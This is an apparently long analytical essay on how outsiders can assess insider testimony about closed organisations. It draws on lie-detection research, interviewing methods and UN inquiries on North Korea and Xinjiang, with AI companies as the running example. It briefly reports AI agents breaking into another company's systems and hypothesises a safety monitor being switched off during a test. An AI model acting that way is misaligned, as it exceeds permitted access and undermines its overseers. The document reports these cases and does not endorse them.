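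Fluency can make a false account seem true. In experiments that varied how long speakers had to prepare, people judged prepared statements slightly more truthful and found them slightly harder to classify as true or false. A whistleblower's written testimony and a company's reply are usually both prepared, with several drafts and a lawyer's review. Confidence is no more reliable than fluency, because someone who sincerely misremembers a meeting has no reason to hesitate.

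Outsiders lose little by having only a transcript. In experiments, judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who heard the speaker, while those who watched silent video did no better than guessing. Meeting the speaker can be a disadvantage. People believed about 65% of what someone told them directly, while third parties believed 56%, and the people in the conversation were no better at telling lies from truths. A reporter who has spent an evening with a source should allow for the chance that meeting them made their account more convincing.

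Even the weak signs of lying may be partly an illusion. If a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers, the usual test counts a difference as statistically significant only if it is larger than about 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people within a group vary). If the true difference is 0.1 standard deviations and journals print only significant results, every published study will either exaggerate it more than sixfold or get its direction wrong. Brennen and Magnussen describe 2019 simulations by the psychologist Timothy Luke, which showed that slight bias of this kind could produce the existing published record even if none of these signs helped people spot a lie. Luke also found that the more often researchers had studied a sign, the less evidence there was that it worked.

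Knowing why someone might lie can help much more than watching them. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) showed judges how speakers behaved and told them what incentives the speakers had. The judges were almost always right about who was lying. But the researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying, whereas AI staff often have several conflicting incentives. A former engineer may resent the manager who dismissed her and also own shares that would lose value if people believed her.

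### Holding back what the interviewer knows

Some interviewing methods do better because they give the interviewer something to compare the account with. Brennen and Magnussen consider strategic use of evidence the most promising by far. The interviewer must already have reliable information that the interviewee doesn't know about, and then:

1. asks for a full account in the interviewee's own words, without mentioning the evidence;
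2. asks specific questions that bear on the evidence, still without revealing it;
3. reveals the evidence late and gradually, from a vague version to a precise one;
4. compares the answers with the evidence, and with each other, at each stage.

*Verbal Lie Detection* gives an example of the third step. The interviewer first mentions only having information that the suspect recently visited the central station. The precise evidence is camera footage of the suspect collecting a package from a deposit box there at 7.30 p.m. on August 24. A liar who doesn't know about the camera will often deny the visit or leave it out, and must then contradict the footage or change the story. An honest person is more likely to have mentioned the visit already.

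In a typical test, researchers tell some volunteers to commit a mock crime and others to do something similar but innocent. Everyone then tries to convince an interviewer of their innocence. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty volunteers contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones did. They also contradicted it more when the interviewer revealed it late or gradually rather than at the start. However, small studies may have exaggerated some of these effects, according to the review.

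Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength*, interviewed 101 people by video call, all playing thieves. Disclosing evidence late again produced more contradictions, though the thieves revealed no more new information. Nobody played an innocent person, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the method would catch honest people in contradictions. Innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

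Training appears to make interviewers more accurate, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Using large language model based AI suspects* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which interviewers practised on computer-generated suspects. Those who received training and feedback judged 87.5% of suspects correctly in their second interview, compared with 41.7% for an untrained group. But the researchers had programmed the suspects to behave as the theory behind the training predicts, so the high score mainly shows that the interviewers had learned that theory. In the 2026 experiment, 78 Chinese volunteers interviewed 78 human mock suspects. Interviewers who had received instruction and practised on suspects simulated by a language model were more accurate than untrained ones, but the researchers called their advantage over interviewers who had received only instruction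 "not particularly robust".

The method also assumes that honest people talk freely. *Do Black and White Innocent Mock Suspects Differ* (Wyler, Liebrenz and Oswald, 2025) questions this. Psychologists attribute innocent suspects' openness to a belief that the world treats people fairly, which is weaker among Black people than among white people. AI staff may be guarded for other reasons. An honest engineer whose lawyer has told her to say as little as possible could easily look evasive.

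Outsiders can use the same approach with much less evidence than the police usually have. Suppose a journalist has a message from Ben giving the hours when the monitoring system was off. She should ask Ana to describe the test and what the dashboard showed, and mention Ben's hours only after Ana has given her own. If the journalist supplies them first, a match is not evidence that either account is true. She should question the company's spokesperson the same way, although journalists often start by reading out the allegation and asking for a comment.

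Asking for the same story again is less useful. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, note that earlier researchers found liars no less consistent than truth-tellers across repeated interviews, presumably because liars learn their story and repeat it. Unexpected questions work better with pairs of people. In an experiment described in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. Lying pairs agreed less than honest pairs about things they hadn't prepared for, such as the layout of a place, and this difference identified liars and truth-tellers with 60 to 80% accuracy. Expected questions revealed no difference. An interviewer who suspects that Ana and Ben have agreed on a story could ask each to draw where everyone sat.

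### Counting the details

Outsiders who have no evidence of their own can still look at what kind of detail an account contains. Liars want to give plenty of detail because it sounds honest, but an investigator might check each false detail. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* calls this the liars' dilemma, and suggests that liars solve it by giving details that nobody can check. The verifiability approach therefore counts checkable details, which *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* describes as linked to specific people, places or times. It would count "I was on the number 25 bus" but not "I was alone in my kitchen".

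Brennen and Magnussen's meta-analysis of 28 comparisons supports only half of this theory. Truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.49 standard deviations, but liars didn't give more uncheckable ones. If both groups' scores for checkable details follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off would sort only about 60% of people correctly. Most of the studies were too small to be reliable, the method's inventors took part in many of those with the largest effects, and nobody had shown that the method works outside the laboratory.

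The approach works better when the interviewer explains beforehand that checkable details matter. An honest speaker then knows what to supply, while a liar must either risk inventing details that could be checked or give very few.

This approach works less well for closed companies, because liars avoid checkable details only when they fear that someone will check them. An employee or company spokesperson who invents a meeting can safely name the room, the date and the people present if the company never releases its calendars. So when outsiders have no access, the number of details that are checkable in principle is weaker evidence of honesty than it was in the experiments. Outsiders should give most weight to details they can check themselves, such as a message on the employee's own phone or the name of a colleague who has since left.

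In criteria-based content analysis, an assessor checks a statement for a longer list of features thought to be more common in real memories than in inventions, including unexpected complications, details that the speaker reports accurately but misunderstands, and admissions of forgetting. Courts in many countries accept these assessments as evidence. One meta-analysis found that the scores of true and invented accounts differed by about one standard deviation, and the same team's update reduced this to 0.74.

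Even with the larger figure, an assessor must choose between poor thresholds. According to Brennen and Magnussen, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of lies would also label 75% of true accounts as lies, while one lenient enough to mislabel only 1% of true accounts would catch fewer than 9% of lies. At the strict threshold, 25% of true accounts and 5% of lies pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of honesty. Failing is very weak evidence of lying, because most true accounts fail too.

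Real assessors probably do worse than the accuracy of about 70% reported in experiments. Researchers often report the accuracy of the statistical rule that best separated true from false accounts in their own experiment, and people working without that rule can't match it. Correcting for this might reduce the method's accuracy to about 58%.

The simplest measure is the total amount of detail. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* calls it the most diagnostic verbal sign but unsuitable for practical use, partly because someone has to transcribe each interview and count the details. An outsider with only one statement also has nothing to compare the count with. The measure is even less suitable for AI staff, because an honest engineer may leave out model names, dates and colleagues' names that she has promised to keep confidential, and her account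 will then seem to lack detail.

Computers have done somewhat better than people at telling true accounts from false ones. In one experiment that Brennen and Magnussen describe, some participants wrote about their real plans for the coming week and others invented accounts of the same plans. A program classified 69% of the accounts correctly, but when people could overrule it, accuracy fell to chance.

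### Honest mistakes

These methods are designed to detect lies, but Ana could be sincere and wrong. In the earlier illustration, she would make her claim with probability 0.2 if it were false. Suppose that honest mistakes account for 0.15 of this and lies for 0.05. A perfect lie detector would rule out only the lies, so her likelihood ratio would rise from 4 to 5.3 (0.8 / 0.15), and belief in her claim would rise from 31% to 37%. An ordinary listener's impression that she is honest would add less than one percentage point.

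Staff can pick up honest mistakes from colleagues. In *Recounting a Common Experience* (2003), the psychologists Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed witnesses different versions of an event and had some of them discuss it with a co-witness. Afterwards, 71% of those who had talked reported something that wasn't in the version they saw. Psychologists call this memory conformity. *The intoxicated co-witness* (Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design with videos of a mock crime, and again found that pairs who had talked recalled more misleading details.

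Witnesses can influence each other's accounts without meeting. *Blame Conformity* notes that a third party, such as a police officer, can pass one witness's account to another, and that misinformation spread this way has ended up in real legal testimony. At an AI company, accounts could spread through a team channel, a lawyer or a reporter calling several employees about the same story.

This makes it harder to tell whether two witnesses are independent. If Ben took a detail from Ana without noticing, he may sincerely say that he saw it himself. Asking him whether he copied her won't reveal it, so an investigator needs to know what he said before they talked, ideally from a message or note written at the time.

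Discussion can also correct mistakes. *Recounting a Common Experience* cites experiments in which pairs of witnesses interviewed together gave more accurate testimony, partly because they corrected each other's errors. Ana and Ben talking to each other may therefore help an outsider who wants the most accurate single account, but it is harmful if the outsider wants to count them as two separate pieces of evidence.

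Questions can introduce errors too. *Magic and memory* lists misleading questions among the sources of memory distortion that psychologists have studied, along with false information received after an event and detailed false memories of entire episodes. An interviewer can ask Ana "What happened to the monitoring?" instead of "Why did your manager switch off the monitoring?", which implies both that someone switched it off and that her manager did it.

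Retelling a story tends to fix one version of it in memory. Each time a witness tells it, she practises the parts she includes and neglects the rest, and a guess she makes in the first telling may feel like a memory by the fifth. Former employees who speak publicly may tell their story to friends, a lawyer, several journalists and a congressional committee.

Suppose Ana attended a meeting two years ago where her manager said, "If the monitor slows down the test, we may have to turn it off." It was an ordinary meeting, and she took no notes. A month later, a colleague told her that the monitor had been off during the test. After she left the company, she read an article about weak safeguards there, and a reporter asked her who had given the order. She now clearly remembers her manager ordering the team to turn the monitor off. The manager did discuss turning it off at the meeting, and it may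 have been off during the test. Ana is wrong only about the order, which is the detail that would make the manager responsible.

Ana could tell this story under oath, with no motive to lie, and every lie detection method could correctly classify her as sincere. The calendar entry would confirm that the meeting happened, but only a recording, minutes or a message from that day could show what the manager said.

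### What laboratories leave out

Low stakes and inexperienced judges probably don't explain the poor results. Most of the judges in these experiments were students, who typically watched a stranger briefly and had nothing to lose by being wrong, and the speakers usually had little to lose either. But Bond and DePaulo found accuracy close to 50% even when the judges were professionals, when the lies were high-stakes, or when the judges had known the speaker for a long time.

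A more serious difference is that experimenters usually make half the statements false. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if almost everyone told the truth, and about 48% of the time if almost everyone lied. Nobody knows what share of claims by AI staff are lies, so the 54% figure can't be applied directly to their claims.

Real investigators can also read old messages, speak to other people and return with new questions a month later. The judges in these experiments on demeanour could do none of this, so the results provide little evidence of how well a patient investigation can establish the facts.

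Researchers have done very little testing with technical experts who are describing confidential work. When an engineer describes a training run, a lay interviewer can't assess some of the details and may mistake jargon for knowledge. The engineer may also have to leave out the most useful details. It would help to bring someone who has the same technical background but no connection to the company.

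### Questioning a member of staff

Interviewers should speak to staff separately and as soon as possible, before the staff compare memories. If they already have, interviewers can ask who has discussed the event with whom, and look for anything written before those discussions. Public hearings, such as those held by the United Nations commission on North Korea, make separation harder because later witnesses can listen to earlier ones. Once everybody has given a separate account, a joint interview may help correct errors.

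The first question should be open, such as "What happened during the test?" The interviewer can then go through the account and ask how the speaker knows each part. For example, Ana may have seen the dashboard herself, heard about the order from Ben and assumed the reason for it. The same approach applies when inspectors interview staff to check compliance with an agreement.

The interviewer next asks for details that someone could check, such as times, ticket numbers and the names of others who were there. She should say that she intends to check them, and not reveal anything she already knows until she has recorded the answers. If a confidentiality agreement prevents Ana from naming a document, she may still be able to say that it exists, who wrote it and roughly when, which is enough for the interviewer to ask the company for that specific document.

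Ana should also feel free to say that she doesn't remember. If the interviewer presses her for an exact date, she may guess, and by the time she testifies she may be sure the guess is right.

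## An inquiry refused entry: the United Nations commission on North Korea

In March 2013 the United Nations Human Rights Council, a body of member states, set up a commission of inquiry on North Korea. That year its three members began investigating prison camps that they couldn't visit and that the North Korean government said didn't exist. Michael Kirby, a retired judge of Australia's highest court, chaired the commission. The other members were Sonja Biserko, a Serbian human rights expert, and Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia, who already reported to the council on North Korea without being able to go there.

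North Korea announced that it would "totally reject and disregard" the resolution that created the inquiry. China also refused the commission's request to interview people who had crossed the border, so the commission turned to people who had reached other countries. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014), more than 80 witnesses and experts testified at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington between August and October 2013. The commission and its staff also held more than 240 confidential interviews and received 80 written submissions.

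### From first interview to public hearing

A secretariat of nine human rights officials did most of the work of choosing and vetting witnesses. They interviewed people before the hearings, established their identities, and wrote notes that included questions to avoid because the answers might endanger somebody. In principle, only people with no close family left in North Korea could testify publicly. The commission turned down some volunteers because it feared for their relatives, and a few who appeared used false names or hid their faces.

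At the hearings, witnesses affirmed that they were telling the truth, and Kirby asked most of the questions. He took each witness through the statement they had already given the secretariat, using questions that didn't suggest an answer. If a witness added a detail picked up from someone who testified before them, the commission could see that it was missing from the earlier statement.

UN inquiries don't usually hold public hearings. In *UN Commission of Inquiry on Human Rights Violations*, Kirby explains that his 34 years as a judge drew him to them, while the staff worried about witnesses' safety, disruption and cost. The commissioners expected critics to say that the witnesses were untruthful or unrepresentative, and they thought the best answer was to let people watch. North Korea's news agency called the witnesses "human scum" and said they had made up their testimony. The commission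 asked for proof, put the accusation to the witnesses, and posted the recordings and transcripts online so that anyone with internet access could judge.

Judging by experiments on lie detection, most viewers would be bad at telling whether the witnesses were truthful. Kirby was impressed by how clear and understated the witnesses were, and he says such impressions were part of how the commission assessed them. They should have been a small part. Publication is more useful because a former neighbour, cellmate or guard may recognise that a name or date is wrong. It also protects witnesses from the inquiry's own mistakes. When one witness complained that the report's editing might have given a false impression of their testimony, the commission could point to the full transcript.

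### What "reasonable grounds" required

The commission treated an event or pattern of conduct as established when it had "a reliable body of information, consistent with other material", that would give "a reasonable and ordinarily prudent person" reason to believe the event or pattern had occurred.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014) generally treated evidence of an individual incident as a reliable body of information only if it came from at least one credible first-hand source and was independently supported by at least one other credible source. Evidence of a pattern needed several first-hand sources. In the few cases where the commission reported information that fell short of this standard, it identified the source so that readers could judge its reliability for themselves.

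**Consistency with other material** is much easier to achieve than independent support, because anyone who has read the published record can tell a false story that fits it. Checking for consistency can expose an account that contradicts known facts, but it adds little support to one that doesn't. The requirement for independent support is therefore the main safeguard against false accounts.

The **prudent person** test sets how sure the commission had to be, without giving a number. Someone can have reason to believe a thing without thinking it more likely than not. The commission described its threshold as lower than the one for sustaining a criminal indictment, but high enough to call for further investigation. Kirby calls the standard "rigorous", which fairly describes the rule about sources but not the threshold.

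The commission also warned that every finding rested on this standard, even where the text didn't repeat the phrase. So a flat statement in the report that guards beat a prisoner means there are reasonable grounds to believe they did. A newspaper that quotes the statement will probably leave out this qualification.

### Judging witnesses and documents

For each witness, the commission considered:

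- political and personal interests, possible biases and any known record of reliability;
- ability to remember, given the person's age, any trauma and the time that had passed;
- position in relation to the events;
- where and how the person got the information;
- reasons for providing it.

The commission then assessed the information separately from its source, for relevance, internal consistency, logic and agreement with other evidence. A witness the commission trusted could still be wrong. This is the distinction between a source's reliability and a statement's credibility, though the commission called the second "validity".

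The commission kept to this distinction in recording some of the testimony. One woman said that in 2001, at an interrogation centre run by the State Security Department (North Korea's secret police), a man in her group died from his injuries and guards made her dig shallow mass graves. She inferred from the digging that people were dying in other cells, and the commission reported those deaths as her inference.

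Several witnesses described the same unusual torture, in which interrogators handcuffed a prisoner's hands behind his back and hung him up so that he could neither stand nor sit. Jeong Kwang-il said the secret police did this to him in Hoeryong for three days at a time. Kim Hyuk, who was 16 when China sent him back, described it from a police facility in Onsong, and Kim Gwang-il, another police detainee, gave the commission a drawing of it. Prisoners of two agencies are unlikely to have invented the same odd detail separately. But human rights groups had published former prisoners' accounts for years, so the match is strongest as evidence when a witness described the torture before hearing about it from anyone else.

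The report doesn't explain the commission's reasoning about every witness. The commission accepted the testimony it cites as truthful unless it states otherwise. Footnotes often give the hearing and the minute of the recording for public witnesses, but only a code for many confidential ones.

The commission counted testimony, satellite images, authenticated video, North Korean laws and the government's public admissions as first-hand evidence. It allowed second-hand accounts from someone the witness knew, and summaries of testimony published by human rights groups, only as support for other evidence. A group's summary adds no independent support if it came from the same former prisoner who later spoke to the commission, and a reader often can't tell whether it did when the group has withheld the name.

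North Korea's own statements gave the commission evidence on some subjects. Successive leaders had spoken openly, even proudly, about songbun, the system that assigns people a social class at birth, and official statistics showed a huge fall in the number of Christians. Some submissions urged the commission to find that the government had committed genocide, and killing Christians for their religion could have met the legal definition. Kirby writes that the commissioners held back because propaganda and official discouragement might also explain the fall. The statistics were good evidence of how many Christians were left, but they did little to establish what had happened to the others.

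The commission was similarly wary of the press. Kirby recalls widespread reports that the leader's executed uncle had been fed to wild dogs. The story turned out to come from Chinese social media. A former girlfriend of the leader, who had supposedly been shot by firing squad, appeared on television in May 2014.

### One finding, from denial to conclusion

North Korea's delegate told a UN review that "so-called political prisoners' camps do not exist", and acknowledged only institutions where convicted criminals reformed through labour. The commission concluded that a large system of political prison camps had existed since the late 1950s and was still operating.

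The commission began with witnesses who had experienced or seen the prison camps. Nine testified publicly, and others spoke confidentially. They included both former prisoners and former guards, which helps because the two groups have different reasons to distort the truth. A prisoner might exaggerate the cruelty, but a guard who describes it is admitting that he took part.

Ahn Myong-chol, one of the guards, said that he and his colleagues had orders to kill all the prisoners if war broke out, so that no evidence of the camps would survive. Former guards from other camps and former officials told the commission in confidence that they knew of the same order. Ahn and others also described drills for carrying it out. The drills are important because anyone who took part in one saw it first-hand, while word of an order can spread between camps as a rumour. The commission was more cautious about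 who gave the order, writing only that it "seems" to have come from Kim Il-sung, the country's founder.

The commission also used commercial satellite images as evidence. Amnesty International supplied images of three camps, and the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, an American group, supplied images of a fourth. At the hearings, former prisoners and guards located camps on the images and pointed out buildings where they said forced labour, torture or executions took place.

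The images and the testimony filled gaps in each other. A picture can show fences, guard posts and housing in a remote valley, but not whether the people inside had a trial or what they had done. The witnesses could explain that, but only for the period before they left. Shin Dong-hyuk, the only person known to have escaped from Camp 14, got out in 2005 (he later withdrew parts of his story). Later images indicated that the camp had since grown. Camp 25 had almost doubled in size since 2006. The report gives its area as 980 square metres, which must be a mistake because the camp held a few thousand people.

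This evidence is somewhat circular, because the witnesses explained the same images that were used to support their testimony. A person who has already studied an image can put plausible labels on the buildings. Asking each witness to draw a map before showing them the image is a better test.

The commission was less certain about the details. It thought it likely, "but not entirely certain", that the secret police ran Camp 25. It couldn't establish what happened to the prisoners in Camp 22, which closed in 2012 and had once held an estimated 30,000 to 50,000 people. Some observers believed that the authorities had moved them to other camps. Others pointed out that satellite images showed too little new construction at those camps to house them all, and reported allegations that many had starved.

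It was also cautious about the total number of prisoners. One research institute estimated 80,000 to 120,000, the American committee 80,000 to 130,000, and a third organisation at least 130,500 before allowing for the closure of Camp 22. The commission noted that these figures were broadly consistent. But researchers had few sources, mainly satellite images and the testimony of a few former guards and prisoners, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent counts would be.

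The commission understood that American and South Korean intelligence services were likely to have sharper images, and it asked for them without success. Governments that supported the inquiry also withheld evidence from it.

### The right of reply

In June and July 2013 the commission wrote to North Korea's mission in Geneva to ask for a meeting and access to the country, and then wrote to the leader, Kim Jong-un. It invited the government to send a representative to the hearings in Seoul, London and Washington. According to Kirby, the representative could have made submissions, called witnesses and, with the commission's permission, questioned other people's witnesses. The commission arranged for South Korea to grant diplomatic immunity to anyone who came.

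Before publication, the commission sent the government its complete findings and asked for comments and factual corrections. It also wrote to Kim Jong-un, summarising the gravest findings and warning him that he might be personally responsible under international criminal law. The government ignored most of these approaches and answered others by repeating that it rejected the inquiry. After publication, according to The Independent, the government called the report "an instrument of political plot", which does not correct any of the findings.

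The commission said it could draw conclusions "more comfortably" where information already met the reasonable-grounds standard, because the government had repeatedly declined the chance to challenge that information. The refusal didn't lower the standard or make up for a missing second source.

That seems right. North Korea had rejected the inquiry before the commission heard any witnesses, so its refusal is very weak evidence that any particular prisoner was telling the truth. But the offers made it harder for the government to complain of unfairness later.

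The refusal also deprived the commission of North Korea's corrections. The commission sent other governments the passages that concerned them and revised some after learning they contained factual errors. North Korea could presumably have found mistakes too. To make up for the government's absence, the commissioners read what it had told other UN bodies and included its figures, even ones they couldn't confirm.

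### Objections to the witnesses

Journalists and some diplomats doubted the evidence because most of the witnesses had chosen to leave North Korea. The commission accepted that most of the witnesses had a poor opinion of the authorities. Its pool of potential first-hand witnesses was no more than 30,000 people. The vast majority lived in South Korea, and most came from provinces bordering China. Kirby replies that so many volunteered that the commission could select a representative sample, but even a carefully chosen sample could represent only the people who had left.

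Escapees may differ from other North Koreans, and this matters far more for some findings than for others. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of North Koreans have a relative in a camp and that these people are six times as likely as everyone else to flee. About 24% of those who flee would then have a relative in a camp, so taking that as the national figure would overstate it almost fivefold. But a few reliable witnesses and a set of photographs can settle whether the camps exist, however unusual the witnesses are.

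Critics also said that the testimony was out of date, since tighter border controls had reduced the number of people escaping. The commission partly agreed, saying it couldn't confirm many of the most recent abuses alleged by campaigners and the press because people needed time to reach safety and more time to find the courage to speak. The satellite images showed that the camps were still operating in 2013, but the commission had to infer how guards were treating prisoners that year from older accounts and the lack of any sign of change.

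Most potential witnesses wouldn't speak to the commission even in confidence, because they believed North Korea was still watching them and might punish their families. Kim Eun-chol, who had spent three years in Camp 15, began speaking publicly after he reached South Korea. The North Korean authorities then executed his brother, and his sister killed herself. Aid workers, diplomats and some UN agencies also held back because they feared losing access to the country.

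This silence probably led the commission to miss abuses rather than to report ones that never happened. It believed, for example, that it had only partly captured the extent of sexual violence. Fear also made the two-source rule harder to satisfy, so a true account may have failed the rule because the only other witness was too frightened to talk.

The most serious objection is that nobody cross-examined the witnesses on North Korea's behalf. The government had turned down the commission's offer to let it question them, but that refusal doesn't make their testimony more reliable. Non-leading questions from a sympathetic chair help witnesses give their accounts but are poor at exposing false ones. A lawyer with the camp's own records might have caught the errors in Shin's story before he admitted them. The commission could have asked an independent lawyer to argue the other side, at least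 for the witnesses it relied on most.

Further hearings don't necessarily help with this. *Report Synopsis and Executive Summary North Korea* (Pillay, Buergenthal and Harmon) describes a December 2016 hearing at which lawyers presented the three judges with evidence from former prisoners and a former guard. New affidavits are useful because investigators can compare them with earlier statements. But a second panel that hears the same kind of witnesses, again without North Korea taking part, is open to the same objection.

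### The UN's guidance on corroboration

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) has supported or run close to 50 inquiries of this kind. Its *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions on International Human Rights* (2015) advises investigators to seek agreement from two other independent and reliable sources for any piece of information, but accepts that this isn't always possible. If the original source is reliable and first-hand, one more may be enough, and it can be the investigator's own observations. For instance, an interviewer who is told about torture may note scars that fit the account. The scars are evidence of an injury, though they don't show who caused it.

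Investigators often have no second source for an account of torture or sexual violence. In such cases, OHCHR allows them to look for support in the account itself, by checking its details against what they know about the place, the alleged perpetrators and their methods, and by asking whether it fits a pattern of similar incidents. These checks add little if newspapers have already described the methods.

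The guidance includes a sample record for a case that resembles testimony from company staff. An official of a prison officers' union, who wants to stay anonymous, gives an investigator a confidential report on conditions in a prison. The investigator notes that the report seems authentic but may need further corroboration. She rates the official's reliability as medium, because he has access to confidential information but may be biased as a union leader. She records this rating in a separate entry so that doubts about him don't affect her assessment of the report.

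OHCHR also reports that inquiries have used different standards of proof. Most have used reasonable suspicion or reasonable grounds to believe, but a few, including the 2011 inquiry on Libya, used the balance of probabilities. OHCHR says the choice may depend on what information an inquiry can get. This is practical, but a government that blocks access may then face findings made on a lower standard, which are easier to dismiss. Anyone comparing two UN reports needs to check which standard each one used.

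### Xinjiang: starting from the government's documents

OHCHR (2022) relied much more on official documents when it assessed the treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in western China. The office had been asking for access since 2018. Three years later the High Commissioner still could report no progress on "meaningful access", according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. In March 2022 China finally agreed to a visit that would include the region.

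OHCHR conducted 40 in-depth interviews, most of them remotely, compared with more than 240 for North Korea. But it had far more official material, including laws, policies, policy papers, statistics and court decisions. China had told a UN committee in 2018 that "vocational training centres" existed for people who had committed minor offences. So OHCHR didn't have to prove that the centres existed, unlike the North Korea commission, which had to prove that there were camps. It could use the interviews to learn how people came to be in the centres and what happened there. Twenty-six of the interviewees said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang since 2016.

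Over a third of the 40 had either never given an interview before or chosen not to make their accounts public. They were therefore less likely to be repeating a story shaped by many retellings, though some may still have read other people's accounts.

OHCHR also had several sets of leaked files that appeared to come from the Chinese authorities. It judged some of them highly likely to be authentic and couldn't verify others. It cited the files only where they agreed with other sources.

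China also responded differently from North Korea. It sent no formal reply to a detailed request for information in March 2021, and it firmly opposed publication of the assessment, as The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position* records. But it did respond to the draft, and OHCHR published that response as an annex at China's request, so readers can compare it with the assessment.

A government can't easily dismiss its own policy papers as the inventions of hostile exiles, but it can dispute what they mean. Official papers also rarely describe mistreatment, so OHCHR still depended heavily on people who had been inside the centres for accounts of what happened there.

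### How far a company resembles a closed country

Much of this applies to an AI company that keeps investigators out. Most of the people who are free to talk have left the company, some of them unhappily, and their knowledge ends on their last day. Current staff have reasons to keep quiet. An outside investigator could copy many of the commission's methods, including taking private statements before any public hearing, rating sources separately from their statements, and sending the company a draft to correct.

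AI companies also behave more like China than North Korea because they publish a good deal and usually answer accusations, so it makes sense to start with what the company has already conceded. Once Altman acknowledged OpenAI's provision on vested equity, for example, outsiders no longer needed testimony that it existed and could focus on how the company had used it.

The comparison is weaker for single events. The commission's best-supported findings concerned practices that many people had experienced in different places over several decades. Two prisoners held ten years apart in different camps are unlikely to make the same mistake. Ana's claim is about a monitoring system during one safety test, and perhaps a dozen people on the same team could have observed it. Interviewing 240 of her colleagues would add very few independent observations.

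Satellite photographs wouldn't help her either, because they don't show whether monitoring software was running inside a data centre. The nearest equivalent is a record the company doesn't control. Hugging Face, for instance, presumably has its own logs of the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

AI staff face much smaller dangers than North Korean witnesses. The risk of losing a job, shares or a lawsuit is enough to keep many of them from speaking publicly, but more should be willing to talk in confidence. If investigators privately approached everyone on Ana's team, offered real protection and found nobody who confirmed her account, they would have better reason to doubt her than the commission had to doubt a lone prisoner.

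The largest difference between North Korea and an AI company is that no court could make Pyongyang open a camp, so the commission had to choose between making a finding on reasonable grounds and probably going many years without one. Courts, regulators and legislatures may be able to compel a company to produce records. If a legislature has reasonable grounds to believe Ana, it should demand the monitoring logs on that basis before it publishes a finding.

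## Accounts later found false: Kuwait, Iraq and North Korea

A false account can get past hearings, intelligence agencies and human rights investigators before anyone exposes it. Three examples are a Kuwaiti girl's 1990 story about babies, an Iraqi engineer's claims about mobile weapons laboratories, and a North Korean prisoner's account of his childhood, parts of which he later withdrew. These cases are famous because the accounts were found false, so we can't use them to estimate how often insiders give false testimony, but they show why careful people believed the accounts and what eventually changed their minds.

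### Kuwait: the incubator story

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and kept independent investigators out. On October 10 a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl spoke to the Congressional Human Rights Caucus in Washington, which gave her name only as Nayirah. She said that while volunteering at al-Addan hospital she had seen Iraqi soldiers enter a room where 15 babies lay in incubators, take the incubators and leave the babies "on the cold floor to die".

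Tom Lantos, a California congressman, said her identity would stay secret to protect her family, according to Democracy Now! (2003). He didn't say that her father was Kuwait's ambassador to the United States.

The caucus was an informal group of members of Congress, not a committee, and its witnesses, including Nayirah, didn't testify under oath. An oath might not have changed much, since Nayirah was an ambassador's daughter and probably had diplomatic immunity. Knowing her surname would have helped listeners more, because they could have seen that she belonged to Kuwait's ruling family, whose government wanted America to go to war. *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992), an investigation by Middle East Watch, a division of Human Rights Watch, found that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing. A lobbying group that got about 95% of its money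 from the Kuwaiti government had hired the firm.

Amnesty International repeated the story that December in a report that quoted an anonymous source saying 312 babies had died this way. Amnesty International (1991) later explained that it had heard the allegation from medical and other sources in different places, and that the allegation was consistent with Iraqi forces' past conduct, including the 1988 chemical attack on Halabja that killed thousands. When critics questioned the number early in 1991, Amnesty checked again, and several sources again appeared to confirm that babies had died on a large scale.

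But those sources had more in common than readers could see. Middle East Watch learned that the anonymous source was Abdel-Rahman al-Sumait, a doctor on the executive committee of the Kuwaiti Red Crescent. He said he had helped to bury 72 babies, and denied giving the figure of 312. The drivers who brought the bodies said soldiers had taken the babies from incubators, and he believed this partly because many of the bodies looked premature.

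Another Red Crescent officer, an orthodontist named Ibrahim Bahbahani, testified to the UN Security Council under a false name. He said he had supervised the burial of 120 newborns and had himself buried 40 whom soldiers had taken from incubators. Three days later he admitted to Middle East Watch that nobody had examined the bodies to find out how they died. A third doctor, Ali al-Huwail, put the deaths at 60 to 70 in November and 92 in January. All three worked for the Kuwaiti government, and none specialised in newborns.

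Several Kuwaiti health workers told Middle East Watch that groups affiliated with the government had warned them not to speak out unless they endorsed the story. With that pressure, outsiders would have heard mostly agreement whether or not the story was true.

Middle East Watch had no more access to Kuwait than Amnesty did, but it was more sceptical. Over four months it interviewed dozens of doctors and other health workers who had got out of Kuwait, most of whom had first-hand knowledge of the hospitals with large maternity units. By late 1990 it thought the story was at best highly exaggerated, and said publicly that it couldn't confirm the story.

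There were also reasons to doubt the numbers. That January, a columnist in the Los Angeles Times (1991) asked whether any Kuwaiti hospital was likely to have 300 incubators, when one of the largest hospitals in Los Angeles had 13. Exiled Kuwaiti health officials put the country's total at about 200. A doctor at Kuwait's medical office in Cairo told Middle East Watch that soldiers had seized 65 of the Maternity Hospital's 120 incubators and thrown out the 55 babies inside. By his own figures, 55 empty incubators remained, and he couldn't explain why the staff hadn't put the babies in them.

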